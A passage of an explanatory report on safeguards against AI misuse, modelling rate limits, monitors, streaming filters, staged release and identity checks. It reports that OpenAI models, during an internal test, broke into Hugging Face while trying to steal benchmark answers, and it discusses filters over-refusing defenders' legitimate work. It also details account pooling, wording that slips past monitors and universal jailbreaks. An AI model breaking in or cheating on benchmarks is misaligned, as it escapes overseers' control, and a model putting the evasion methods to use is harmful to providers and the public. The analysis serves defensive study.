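On either account, the order also cut off defenders. Some allied governments were already using Mythos to find flaws in critical systems, according to Just Security, and they lost access too. Each flaw they would have found and fixed in that time stayed open longer.

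No one could tell from the withdrawal whether attackers had already misused Fable 5, but Anthropic's records could help. Anthropic still had the data from the first three days when the model returned, because its rule was to store data for 30 days. In September Anthropic reported that it had found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models in the cases it had investigated through August. This makes it less likely that attackers obtained much before the shutdown, although Anthropic can report only the misuse it has detected.

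## Rate limits: bounding what is delivered before detection

Some of the attackers Anthropic found had been using its models for weeks or months. A provider that cannot find misuse faster can still limit how much a user receives before detection. A *rate limit* does this by capping the output a user can get in a given period, for example at 100 answers a day. How much it helps depends on the review and the ban that come later.

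### How much a user receives before the ban

Suppose a rate limit caps a user at *c* outputs a day, and the user requests only hazardous outputs and reaches the cap every day. A monitor checks each output just after delivery and flags it with probability *p*. After the first flag, the provider takes *d* days (the review delay) to review the account and close it.

The user first receives every output up to and including the one that the monitor flags. On average this takes 1/*p* outputs, just as a die takes six rolls on average to show a six. The user then receives *c* outputs a day for the *d* days of the review. The expected exposure is therefore

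$$\frac{1}{p} + c\,d$$

If the monitor flags one hazardous output in twenty (*p* = 0.05) and the review takes two days, a cap of 100 outputs a day lets the user collect an average of 20 before the first flag and 200 during the review, for a total of 220. A cap of 10 a day reduces the total to 40, and a cap of one a day reduces it to 22. Lower caps shrink only what the user collects during the review, and only a better monitor can reduce the 20 collected before the flag.

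The cap and the review delay matter only through their product, so a faster review has the same effect as a lower cap. With the cap left at 100, cutting the review from two days to just under five hours also brings the total down to 40 without slowing down other customers, but it takes more reviewers. In the earlier example of a service with 10,100 flagged accounts, staff needed about three weeks to check them all, so an attacker at the end of that queue would collect about 200 more outputs even with a cap of 10.

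### How many outputs the harm needs

Suppose a particular harm needs *k* outputs. The user is sure to get *cd* of them during the review, so the monitor has to miss enough outputs beforehand for the user to collect the rest. The output that triggers the flag counts too, because the user has already received it. The chance of collecting all *k* before the ban is

$$P = \begin{cases} (1-p)^{\,k-cd-1} & \text{if } k > cd \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

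If a harm needs 50 outputs, a cap of 100 does not prevent it, because the user gets 200 during the review alone. With a cap of 10, the user gets 20 during the review and so needs 30 by the first flag. That requires the monitor to miss the first 29, which has a probability of 0.95²⁹, or about 0.23.

| Outputs the harm needs | Chance of success with a cap of 100 a day | Chance of success with a cap of 10 a day |
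|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 100% | 23% |
| 100 | 100% | 1.7% |
| 250 | 8% | Less than 0.001% |

No cap above zero helps against a single-output hazard, because the user needs only the first answer.

A cap helps only if it keeps the user from finishing during the review. With a two-day review and a harm that needs 50 outputs, the cap must be below 25 a day. Lowering the cap can reduce the risk only so far, because even if the provider closed the account the instant the monitor raised a flag, the user would still have an 8% chance of collecting all 50. Improving the monitor can do more. If it flags one output in ten instead of one in twenty, the chance with a cap of 10 a day falls from 23% to about 5%.

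Caps therefore look most promising for harms that take a lot of help. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs* bases its countermeasures on the assumption that a model would have to answer at least hundreds, and possibly thousands, of queries to substantially enable catastrophic bioterrorism. If so, even a fairly generous cap could leave much of the work unfinished when the user is banned. But the assumption may become less true as models give more complete answers.

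### Several accounts

The calculation changes if the user has more than one account. Suppose the user splits the 50 outputs across five accounts, each capped at 10 a day. The user needs only 10 outputs from each account and can collect 20 while that account is under review. The user is therefore certain to get all 50, even if the monitor flags the first output on every account.

Three accounts would be enough, because each is sure to deliver at least 21 outputs. If someone has two accounts and uses one to finish what the other leaves undone, the cap lowers their chance of getting enough outputs from certainty to only about 93%, compared with 23% for one account.

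Some groups have thousands of accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account. One proxy network, a business that resells access, ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. Even if each account were limited to 10 answers a day, 20,000 accounts could obtain 200,000 answers a day.

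These laboratories wanted volume, and a person planning an attack may lack their money and contacts, but pooling accounts doesn't require a large organisation. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 513 open-source projects that repackage free access to AI services so that other programs can use it. It traced 1,588 routes from these projects to the services and found that 304 (19.1%) could choose or rotate between accounts, which lets a user draw on several free allowances.

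Of the 62 services whose terms Hou and colleagues could examine, 49 restricted getting around usage limits, and 35 restricted holding several accounts or claiming free allowances repeatedly. These terms give a provider grounds for a ban, but they do not help the provider identify which accounts belong to the same person.

A customer who switches accounts may have no bad intentions. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a design guide for the software that runs AI agents, treats moving to another account with the same provider as one ordinary response to reaching a rate limit. A business may have several accounts for good reasons, so a provider that banned everyone who switched would ban many legitimate customers.

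A cap works as intended only if it applies to each person rather than each account, so the provider needs some form of identity check. It can also look for accounts that act together. Anthropic noticed that accounts it attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times. If the provider links a user's five accounts after the first flag and suspends them all, the user loses most of the advantage of having five.

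### Where the assumptions fail

The formulas assume that the monitor is equally likely to flag each output and that its results are independent. In practice the results are probably correlated, because an attacker whose wording gets one request past the monitor will tend to use similar wording for the next.

Suppose there are equal numbers of careless and careful attackers, and the monitor flags 9% of the careless ones' outputs but only 1% of the careful ones', so the average is still 5%. With a cap of 10 outputs a day, careless attackers have about a 6% chance of collecting 50 outputs, while careful ones have about a 75% chance. Compared with a monitor that flags 5% of every attacker's outputs, the average chance rises from 23% to 41%, and the expected exposure rises from 40 outputs to about 76. A provider that measures only its monitor's average performance will therefore underestimate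 the danger from careful attackers.

Monitors that look at a user's whole history make long projects riskier for the attacker than the formula suggests, because the chance of a flag rises as suspicious requests accumulate. Brown and colleagues' larger monitoring model, for example, recognised misuse better when it judged a user's prompts together. Spreading the work over several accounts weakens this effect because each account has a shorter history.

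The formula also leaves out the time between a hazardous output and the alert. The user keeps collecting outputs during that time, so *d* should include it. In the invented timeline, this raises *d* from 19 hours to 48.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly clear one attacker in four, that attacker continues until the next alert and review, and the expected exposure with a cap of 10 rises from 40 outputs to about 53.

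The formula can understate how much caps help, because it assumes that detection depends on how many outputs the monitor sees. Detection through an outsider's tip or an investigator's search may depend more on how much time has passed. Suppose the first alert comes after ten days on average, regardless of usage, and review takes another two. In those twelve days, the user can get 1,200 outputs with a cap of 100 a day, or 120 with a cap of 10. The lower cap reduces the outputs delivered before the alert as well as those delivered during the review. Since several of the published cases began with tips or investigations, a cap may help more in practice than the worked example implies, at least against a user with one account.

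### The uplift model

Clymer and colleagues focus on time instead of the number of outputs. Their *uplift model* estimates how much extra harm an AI assistant causes when its safeguards slow misuse. It covers novices, people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

The model starts with a baseline without the assistant. Experts estimate how long novices are willing to keep trying, and they estimate a curve that shows a novice's chance of success after a given time spent on the attempt. Tests of the assistant's dangerous capabilities then supply a second curve, which shows the chance of success with an assistant that answers every request. The second curve is higher because the assistant saves time.

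Next, Clymer and colleagues work out how much time the safeguards put back. A red team, a group whose job is to get past the safeguards, tries to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests while the developer records how long this takes. If a novice makes *Q* requests a day, then *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days without safeguards. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes another *E*(*r*) days, then

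$$s_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = s_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

where $s_{\text{pre}}$ is the chance of success with the unprotected assistant and $s_{\text{post}}$ is the chance with the protected one. The novice can reach the same chance of success as before but gets there later, and may give up first.

The risk in each case is

$$R = aD \int_0^\infty s(t)\, f(t)\, dt$$

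where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the expected damage from a success, *s*(*t*) is the relevant success curve and *f*(*t*) describes how long novices keep trying. The uplift is the risk with the protected assistant minus the risk with no assistant.

For example, imagine 20 attempts a year. Half of the novices quit after 20 days and half after 60, and the safeguards make everything take three times as long.

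| Situation | Success by day 20 | Success by day 60 | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 1% | 0.11 |
| Unprotected assistant | 10% | 30% | 4.0 |
| Protected assistant | 1% | 10% | 1.1 |

The protected assistant adds about one success a year (1.1 − 0.11), compared with almost four for the unprotected one. The developer multiplies these numbers by the damage from each success to get the expected damage.

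Equation 2 of the paper, which gives the risk with no assistant, contains a misprint. It uses the success curve for the unprotected assistant, when it should clearly use the separate curve the paper defines for the no-assistant case. The printed equation would give an uplift of 1.1 − 4.0 = −2.9 in this example, which would mean that releasing the assistant prevents attacks.

#### Bans and caps in the model

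Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring the effect of bans separately. Repeatedly banning red team members would leave them less time to look for weaknesses and make the results more erratic. So in the main test, the developer leaves their accounts open but tells them when it would have banned them, and adds a time penalty to their score. A second red team tries to get past the identity checks to find out how long the penalty should be. Experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team cannot try.

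A ban therefore counts as a delay in the model. If a novice is banned four times and needs three days to return each time, the bans add 12 days to the attempt but do not lower the chance of success the novice has already reached.

The model does not include a rate limit among its safeguards, but it assumes that novices want a fixed number of answers a day and gain nothing useful from more. In the paper's sample argument, experts put that number at no more than three. If they are right, a cap of 100 or even 10 a day would not slow such a novice down. With either cap, the novice would collect six answers during a two-day review, bringing the expected total to 26, with about an 11% chance of reaching 50. Only a cap of one or two a day would slow this person down. Someone who hands the work to an AI agent could use answers much faster, so a higher cap might still affect them.

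#### Three months against one

Clymer and colleagues also used the model to estimate how quickly a developer must respond when its safeguards fail. They simulated many novices starting attempts at random times. At a chosen moment, a universal jailbreak appears, which is a method that gets an AI model to answer any harmful request. From then on, every novice continues from the point they have reached, progressing as fast as they would with an unprotected assistant.

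The risk rises gradually to its new level because each attempt takes time. With the example settings, it takes three months to cross the hypothetical developer's threshold for unacceptable risk. The developer promises to improve the safeguards or restrict access within one month, which leaves two months to spare.

That result depends heavily on its assumptions. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month period arbitrary and the uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They also assume that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people make attempts or when they start. This seems optimistic, since news of a jailbreak that works on everything could attract people who otherwise wouldn't have tried. Even if the developer restricts access after a month, the novices keep the answers they got during that month, so the risk may not immediately return to its old level.

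The simulation also assumes that harm happens slowly. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests, and that a one-month response is too slow if a jailbreak lets someone cause large-scale harm in a few days. They leave such fast harms as an open question. Exploits can be among them, since a single user could finish hundreds of exploits in a month at the pace of GPT-5.5's successful ExploitGym runs.

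### Caps in force in 2026

Providers have rate limits, but most are far too high to bound misuse as the worked example does. According to OpenAI's *Rate limits*, a customer who has bought $5 of credit can send GPT-6 Astra up to 5,000 requests a minute through its programming interface. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists a limit of 4,000 requests a minute for Claude Fable 5.2 on the lowest standard tier. The average successful ExploitGym run took 257 requests, which OpenAI's limit would allow in about three seconds.

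Limits on tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, will often stop a customer before the request limit does. Spending limits are tighter still. Both companies limit customers on their lowest paid tier to $500 a month. A successful ExploitGym run cost $23, so $500 would pay for about 21 runs, which the customer could complete one after another in less than 18 hours. The limit on the highest standard tiers is $200,000 a month.

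Subscribers to chat services face lower caps. OpenAI's *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex* estimates that the Plus plan allows 5 to 45 Astra messages every five hours in OpenAI's tools for office work and programming. A user who never stopped could send 24 to 216 messages a day, although a weekly limit may apply first. Depending on its exact value, such a cap could substantially hinder a project that needed 50 outputs. But one message can start a task with many steps, so the number of messages is a poor measure of how much useful output the user gets.

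Users can also pay to get past these caps. Eligible Plus and Pro subscribers can buy a reset that immediately restores their five-hour and weekly allowances, and the Pro plans have no five-hour limit. Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI removed the cap on ordinary text chats with a smaller model, even for free users.

The strictest cap in these examples applies to GPT-6 Pro, a version of Astra for hard questions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* lists a limit of 15 messages a month on the Business Standard plan. A user who needed 50 answers would have to wait until the fourth month. However, the subscriber has a separate allowance for Astra in the work and programming tools, so reaching the cap does not cut off access to the underlying model.

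Providers seem to set these limits mainly according to how much computing power they have. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both changed their limits although their models had become no more or less dangerous. In May, Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits for its programming agent Claude Code on most paid plans. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* explains that new computing capacity made the increases possible. 9to5Google's *Claude Code is getting higher usage limits, doubled for most users* reports that the lowest tier of the programming interface also got a 900% increase in the text it could generate each minute, a tenfold rise like the one from a cap of 10 to a cap of 100 in the worked example. In August, OpenAI brought back five-hour limits to manage its computing resources, according to Android Authority's *ChatGPT Plus users have annoying limits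 to slow them down once again* (2026).

Rate limits are also partly meant to prevent misuse. Anthropic starts many new customers on lower limits to prevent fraud and abuse, and raises them automatically as customers build up a history. OpenAI's example of misuse is someone flooding the service with requests to overload it. A limit of thousands of requests a minute works well against that, but a person collecting 50 hazardous answers will stay far below it.

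Both companies also set their limits for whole organisations. If a developer builds an app on a model, all of the app's users share one large allowance, so a single attacker could use a lot without raising the total much. OpenAI advises developers to set their own limit for each user and to block or manually review anyone who exceeds it.

### Limits for sensitive topics only

A provider can set a lower limit on requests that a classifier flags as sensitive. A user might get 100 answers a day in all but only 10 on certain kinds of biology or computer security. Most people would never notice the lower limit.

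How well this works depends on the classifier. Suppose it recognises 80% of hazardous requests. An attacker who sends 100 a day receives outputs for 10 of the 80 recognised requests and all 20 missed ones, or 30 in total. With the same monitor and a two-day review, the expected exposure is 20 + 60 = 80 outputs. That is much lower than the 220 under a general cap of 100, but twice the 40 under a cap of 10 on all requests.

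The general cap still matters because without it, the attacker could send 1,000 requests a day and receive answers to the 200 that the classifier missed. Brown and colleagues point out that attackers can also divide harmful work into requests that each look harmless. A classifier that judges requests one at a time may therefore miss more than its test results suggest.

A provider can also wait for an alert and then lower the cap for that user alone. OpenAI does something similar for its models with advanced cybersecurity abilities. When it detects enough signs of suspicious activity, it may limit access to the model while it reviews the case. OpenAI expects this to affect only a small portion of traffic but warns that it will sometimes flag legitimate security work.

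In the worked example, suppose everyone has a cap of 100 outputs a day, but an alert lowers it to 5 until the review is over. The user collects 10 outputs during the two-day review, and the expected exposure is 30. The chance of collecting 50 outputs falls to about 14%, compared with 23% under a permanent cap of 10. Users who never trigger an alert keep their full allowance. An innocent user who triggers one still gets some service during the review, which is less harsh than a suspension.

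The alert has to come quickly, though. At 100 outputs a day, the user gets about four more for each hour between the flagged output and the lower cap. A user with five accounts can also defeat this arrangement, since they can get at least 11 outputs from each.

### The cost to legitimate users

A cap low enough to stop a 50-output project would disrupt much ordinary work. The beginners in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial sent an average of 23 prompts a day, so a daily cap of 10 would have blocked more than half their prompts.

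A limit of 10 calls a day would hinder agents more, since an agent that needed 257 calls to fix a program would take 26 days. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* lists what its software can do when an account runs out: wait, switch to another account, switch to another model, or stop. Waiting delays the work, and a different model may do it less well. The guide requires the software to tell the user whenever a model other than the one they chose has written the reply.

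A cap that affects a small share of users can still restrict far more legitimate users than attackers. When Anthropic announced weekly limits for its subscribers in 2025, it estimated that the limits would affect fewer than 5% of subscribers (statement quoted in Willison, 2025). Some customers were running Claude Code around the clock, and one had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of the model on a $200 plan. Anthropic called these uses "remarkable" and wanted to enable them, but the heaviest were very expensive to support. In the earlier example of a service with a million users and 100 attackers, a cap that affected 5% of users would restrict 50,000 people. Many of the attackers might not be among them, because a person who needs a few dozen answers is not a heavy user.

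Rate limits are a particular problem for security researchers, whose work resembles an attacker's and can use just as much computing. OpenAI's automated search of the Linux kernel cost about $1,270 for each flaw it found and patched. At that price, an outside researcher with a $500 monthly limit would need about two and a half months to find and fix one flaw.

Customers can ask for higher limits, and both companies raise them automatically for established customers. This avoids restricting many legitimate businesses, but it also makes their accounts more valuable to steal, because a thief who takes a large customer's API key gets that customer's limits too.

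## Filters, staged release and identity checks before delivery

A rate limit cannot prevent harm that requires only one output, so a provider also has to act before it delivers the first answer. It can control what the model learns, train it to refuse, check each prompt and answer, or decide who may use the model.

### Leaving hazardous material out of training

A developer can remove material on a dangerous subject, such as cyberattacks, from its training data before training begins. A jailbreak cannot extract knowledge the model never acquired. Developers of open-weight models have the most reason to try this, because they cannot filter answers once other people run the model on their own machines.

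The Chinese company Moonshot says it cut the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it introduced in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks in Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, while the released version solved 81%. The company's previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

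The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the 57-point gain it would otherwise have made over the previous model. This is probably because writing exploits draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. K3.1 Pro scored within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of AI coding agents. Removal may work better for specialised facts with few other uses.

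Attackers who have the weights can also recover some of the lost performance by training the model further on the missing material. DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test.

### Training a model to refuse

Most developers let the model learn the skill and then train it not to use that skill for harm. They show it harmful requests paired with refusals until it declines similar requests. A model trained this way can also offer a safer alternative. In an example from OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), a user asks for an exploit for a published flaw. GPT-5.5 may decline and suggest a program that checks whether the user's own software has the flaw.

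Refusal training works much less well against people who try to get around it. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a Claude model without any filters refused only 14% of a set of jailbreak attempts concerning chemical weapons.

Users of an open-weight model can also train away its refusals, though they may not need to. When British and American government testers evaluated Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits and carry out offensive cyber operations, according to TechInformed.

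### Filters on prompts and answers

A filter is separate from the model it protects, so a prompt that gets past the model's training does not automatically get past the filter. Sharma and colleagues built theirs from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, the list permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model without safeguards then writes example prompts and answers of both kinds, and the researchers use software to translate and rephrase them for variety. They train one classifier on the prompts and another on the answers. When a new threat appears, they can edit the list and repeat the process.

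Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of an early version of its Constitutional Classifiers, which filter a model's inputs and outputs, and invited 405 people to look for one. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But that version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. An improved version refused over 95% of a set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the unfiltered model. It also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

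A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two filters with one that reads each answer together with its question, because an answer can look harmless on its own. To reduce the computation needed, they then added a *probe*, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity as it writes. The probe checks all traffic with almost no extra computation and passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier. The final decision gives the two scores roughly equal weight.

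The next table compares four designs. In it, a serious hole is a method that got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer.

| Design | Attempts by testers | Serious holes found | Real traffic refused | Computing cost compared with the first design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
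| One filter for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Probe, then a larger filter | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The last design has the lowest rate of serious holes, but testers found only one, which is too few to rank it reliably above the two designs before it. There is stronger evidence that filters have improved since the first design. Testers found eight serious holes in about 993,000 attempts on the three newer designs, and would have found about 19 at the first design's rate. The last design's clearest advantage is its low cost, which makes it practical to check every conversation.

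These results still depend on who tested the designs. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

### The words already sent

When a service streams its answers, the filter has to judge an answer before the model has finished writing it. Sharma and colleagues trained their answer classifier to estimate, after each token, the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. The service cuts the stream at the first token *n* for which

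$$P(\text{harmful answer} \mid t_1, \dots, t_n) > \theta$$

where $t_1, \dots, t_n$ are the tokens so far and *θ* is a threshold the provider chooses. The user keeps everything sent before the cut.

A lower threshold stops dangerous answers earlier but also interrupts more harmless ones, since a chemistry lesson and a weapons recipe can begin with the same sentence. Cunningham and colleagues reduced these false alarms by averaging the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens, so that a single odd word does not stop an answer. This averaging probably lets a few more words through before the filter reacts.

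Published attack success rates can leave out this leakage. In one set of tests on about 7,000 recorded exchanges, Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as blocked if the filter flagged it at any point in the answer, even near the end. They acknowledge that this may understate how often attacks succeed. Software faults can also delay the cut-off after detection. During the first bounty programme, an error delivered up to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, after the filter had flagged the answer, which made it seem that one participant had found a universal jailbreak.

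If the provider holds the whole answer until the filter has finished, the user receives no unchecked text. In the invented timeline, the answer streamed from 09:00:03 to 09:00:40, so the user would wait 37 seconds longer for the first word. The last word would arrive only slightly later, after a final check. As a compromise, a provider can delay the stream by a few seconds. With a five-second delay, the user receives none of a dangerous passage if the filter recognises it within five seconds of its first word.

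Holding an answer back until all of it has been checked is less inconvenient when the reader is an AI agent rather than a person. An agent usually needs a complete instruction before it can act, so it gains little from seeing half of one and loses only the time the check takes. Holding agents' answers would help with exploits in particular, because agents can write them with little human involvement.

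### What rare misuse does to a good filter

Like the account detector in the earlier example, a filter mostly stops innocent people, because so few requests are harmful. Take a service that receives a million requests a day, of which ten are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest. Each day it blocks about 1,000 legitimate requests and 9.5 harmful ones on average, and one harmful answer escapes every two days. The harmful share of what it blocks is

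$$\frac{10 \times 0.95}{10 \times 0.95 + 999{,}990 \times 0.001} \approx 0.9\%$$

A stricter filter might catch 99% of harmful requests and wrongly block 1% of legitimate ones. It would let through one harmful answer every ten days and block about 10,000 legitimate requests a day. For each additional harmful answer it stopped, it would block about 22,500 more legitimate requests. That trade would be well worth making if one such answer could start an epidemic, but not if it could only help someone deface a website.

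A filter that catches 95% of attempts gives less protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, 14 attempts give a better than even chance of getting at least one answer.

However, the provider learns of each blocked attempt before it has delivered anything hazardous, so a ban at that point can still prevent the first delivery. If the provider closes the account after three blocked requests, the attacker's chance of getting an answer falls to about 14%. If the attacker uses five accounts, the chance rises to about 54%.

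A strict three-block rule would catch ordinary customers too. Someone who sends 100 harmless requests a day would trigger three false alarms in an average month. The provider would do better to look for several blocks close together, or for repeatedly reworded requests.

### Fable 5's safety margin

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, it set its filtering classifiers to trigger even on many requests that were probably harmless. It calls this band of requests a safety margin. A jailbreak that only slightly defeats the classifiers should then reach material inside the margin rather than dangerous answers.

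Anthropic also made false alarms less disruptive. When the classifiers flagged a question about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

The average hides large differences between users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that about 8% of the tasks run by the testing company Artificial Analysis went to the older model, most of them science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, recorded refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. A virologist could hardly use Fable 5 for work, even though a novelist might never notice the filter.

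Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch because building a more precise filter first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. In August it introduced a retrained classifier that sent about 85% fewer biology questions to a weaker model. Fable 5 now usually answers people asking about symptoms or test results, but questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

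Those subjects are hard to divide into safe and dangerous parts. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom, in which scientists isolated the components that make a victim's blood pressure collapse. Someone planning harm can describe the work as ordinary research, so the filter receives much the same words from them as from a real researcher.

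The strict settings made Fable 5 harder to misuse. An outside bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. In one external partner's tests, the model complied with none of the harmful single-message cyber requests, even when the partner added one of 30 public jailbreak techniques. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test, and within days of the launch Amazon's researchers had found the narrower method that led to the June shutdown. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, so it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. That would still be too late if a single output were enough to cause serious harm.

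Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic originally hid Fable 5's restrictions on using the model to develop other advanced language models, then apologised and made them visible. Hiding a restriction gives attackers less to experiment with, but honest users then don't know that they are getting a worse answer than the model could give.

### Staged release

A provider can also hold a model back from the public while a small group uses it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only about 40 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview because it considered the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws too dangerous for wide release, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). This programme, Project Glasswing, was for organisations that defend important software and infrastructure. Anthropic later extended it to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen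 countries.

Staged release is meant to give defenders a head start on many flaws at once, by letting them find and fix the flaws before attackers have a comparable model. In the earlier patching example, that kind of head start halved the number of successful attacks when the patch came out a month before attacks began.

How long the head start lasts depends on competitors as well as on Anthropic. Logan Graham, who leads the company's frontier red team, said in April that the world should prepare for these capabilities to be widely available in "6, 12, 24 months". In *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier expects other models to match Mythos sooner, within months, with open-source models taking slightly longer. He thinks smaller models can already match its performance with more sophisticated prompting.

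If Schneier is right, staged release delays most of the danger but does not remove it. The delay can still be valuable, but only if the selected organisations find flaws quickly and users install the patches.

Anthropic has since turned the early stage of release into a permanent split between vetted users and the public. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model for vetted security teams and life scientists, while the public gets Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with more safeguards. The filter now blocks different requests depending on who the user is.

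### Verified access

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber applies this idea on a larger scale. Users can qualify for fewer refusals by submitting a photo of a government ID, which an outside company, Persona, processes (Willison, 2026).

In May 2026 OpenAI offered three levels of access. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for a published flaw. For verified defenders, it would write one to test whether a patch worked, but would not run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group under closer supervision, would also run exploits against live websites for jobs such as authorised attempts to break into a client's systems. OpenAI had trained it mainly to refuse less, not to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

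An identity check can establish who someone is but not what they intend to do. Peter Williams, the manager who sold his employer's exploits to a Russian broker, could easily have passed one. Identity checks are more useful for keeping banned users from returning.

Attackers may find it easier to steal a verified account than to qualify for one. From 1 June 2026, OpenAI required individual users of its most permissive cyber models to use a phishing-resistant login, while organisations could certify that they already had one.

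Providers also need to see what verified users do, especially because these users face weaker filters. Anthropic's 30-day storage rule covers Mythos models by default, but some security customers who already had an exemption can keep it for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic is preparing a system that will run automated checks on records stored on the customer's own computers. Until that system is ready, Anthropic may have no record of the answers those customers receive.

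Selective access also gives AI companies considerable power over the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that these companies now help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. A large bank can probably get through an application process more easily than a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program, yet attackers may target all three.

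### When filters block defenders

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. To work out what the agent had done, the company's staff first tried using leading models from commercial providers to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. The log was full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

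The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on the company's own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attack data and the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

Other defenders had faced a milder version of the problem a month earlier. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that Fable 5 had passed his routine incident response and forensics work to Opus 4.8, so he still got answers, but from a weaker model.

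Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that defenders cannot rely on tools during an attack if those tools refuse to examine malicious code or may flag the defenders' accounts. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, also quotes David Sacks, who said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle easily. Delangue's business depends on open models, and Sacks had defended the withdrawal of Fable 5 only a month earlier, but they had a strong case on this task. GLM-5.2 was free to download and did the analysis, so the filters delayed the defenders without denying attackers anything.

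The attack was weaker evidence that filters fail to restrain attackers than it first appeared. Five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI (2026) revealed that its own models had carried out the intrusion during an internal test, while trying to steal the answers to ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark. Delangue had said that attackers "don't respect any guardrails", but in this case OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and switched off its usual filters to measure their full abilities.

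Sacks's argument also depends on what open models can do. In the British and American tests, Kimi K3 ran its own code on none of 41 tasks involving flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web code. The strongest models in the comparison succeeded on 20 on average, and the American closed models among them were tested with their safeguards off. At that time, a filter on exploit writing denied attackers help they could not get from Kimi K3. Moonshot's own test scores had risen by October, which suggests that the filter's benefit is shrinking. As it shrinks, blocking defenders becomes harder to justify.

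Hugging Face said the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other companies to choose a capable model they can run themselves and have it ready before an attack. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme only after the intrusion. Verification helps most when a company completes it in advance, because an agent can break in over a weekend, when nobody may be available to approve an application.

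Anthropic responded to similar complaints by narrowing its filters and widening its access programmes. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 is allowed to scan source code for flaws but passes requests to write exploits to an older model. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that the company would build Mythos into existing security products. A hospital could then benefit from the model without applying for access, and the product could limit what its users request. This arrangement would suit routine protection better than an emergency like Hugging Face's, in which investigators have to give the model the attacker's code.

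## When liability and punishment after the fact are enough

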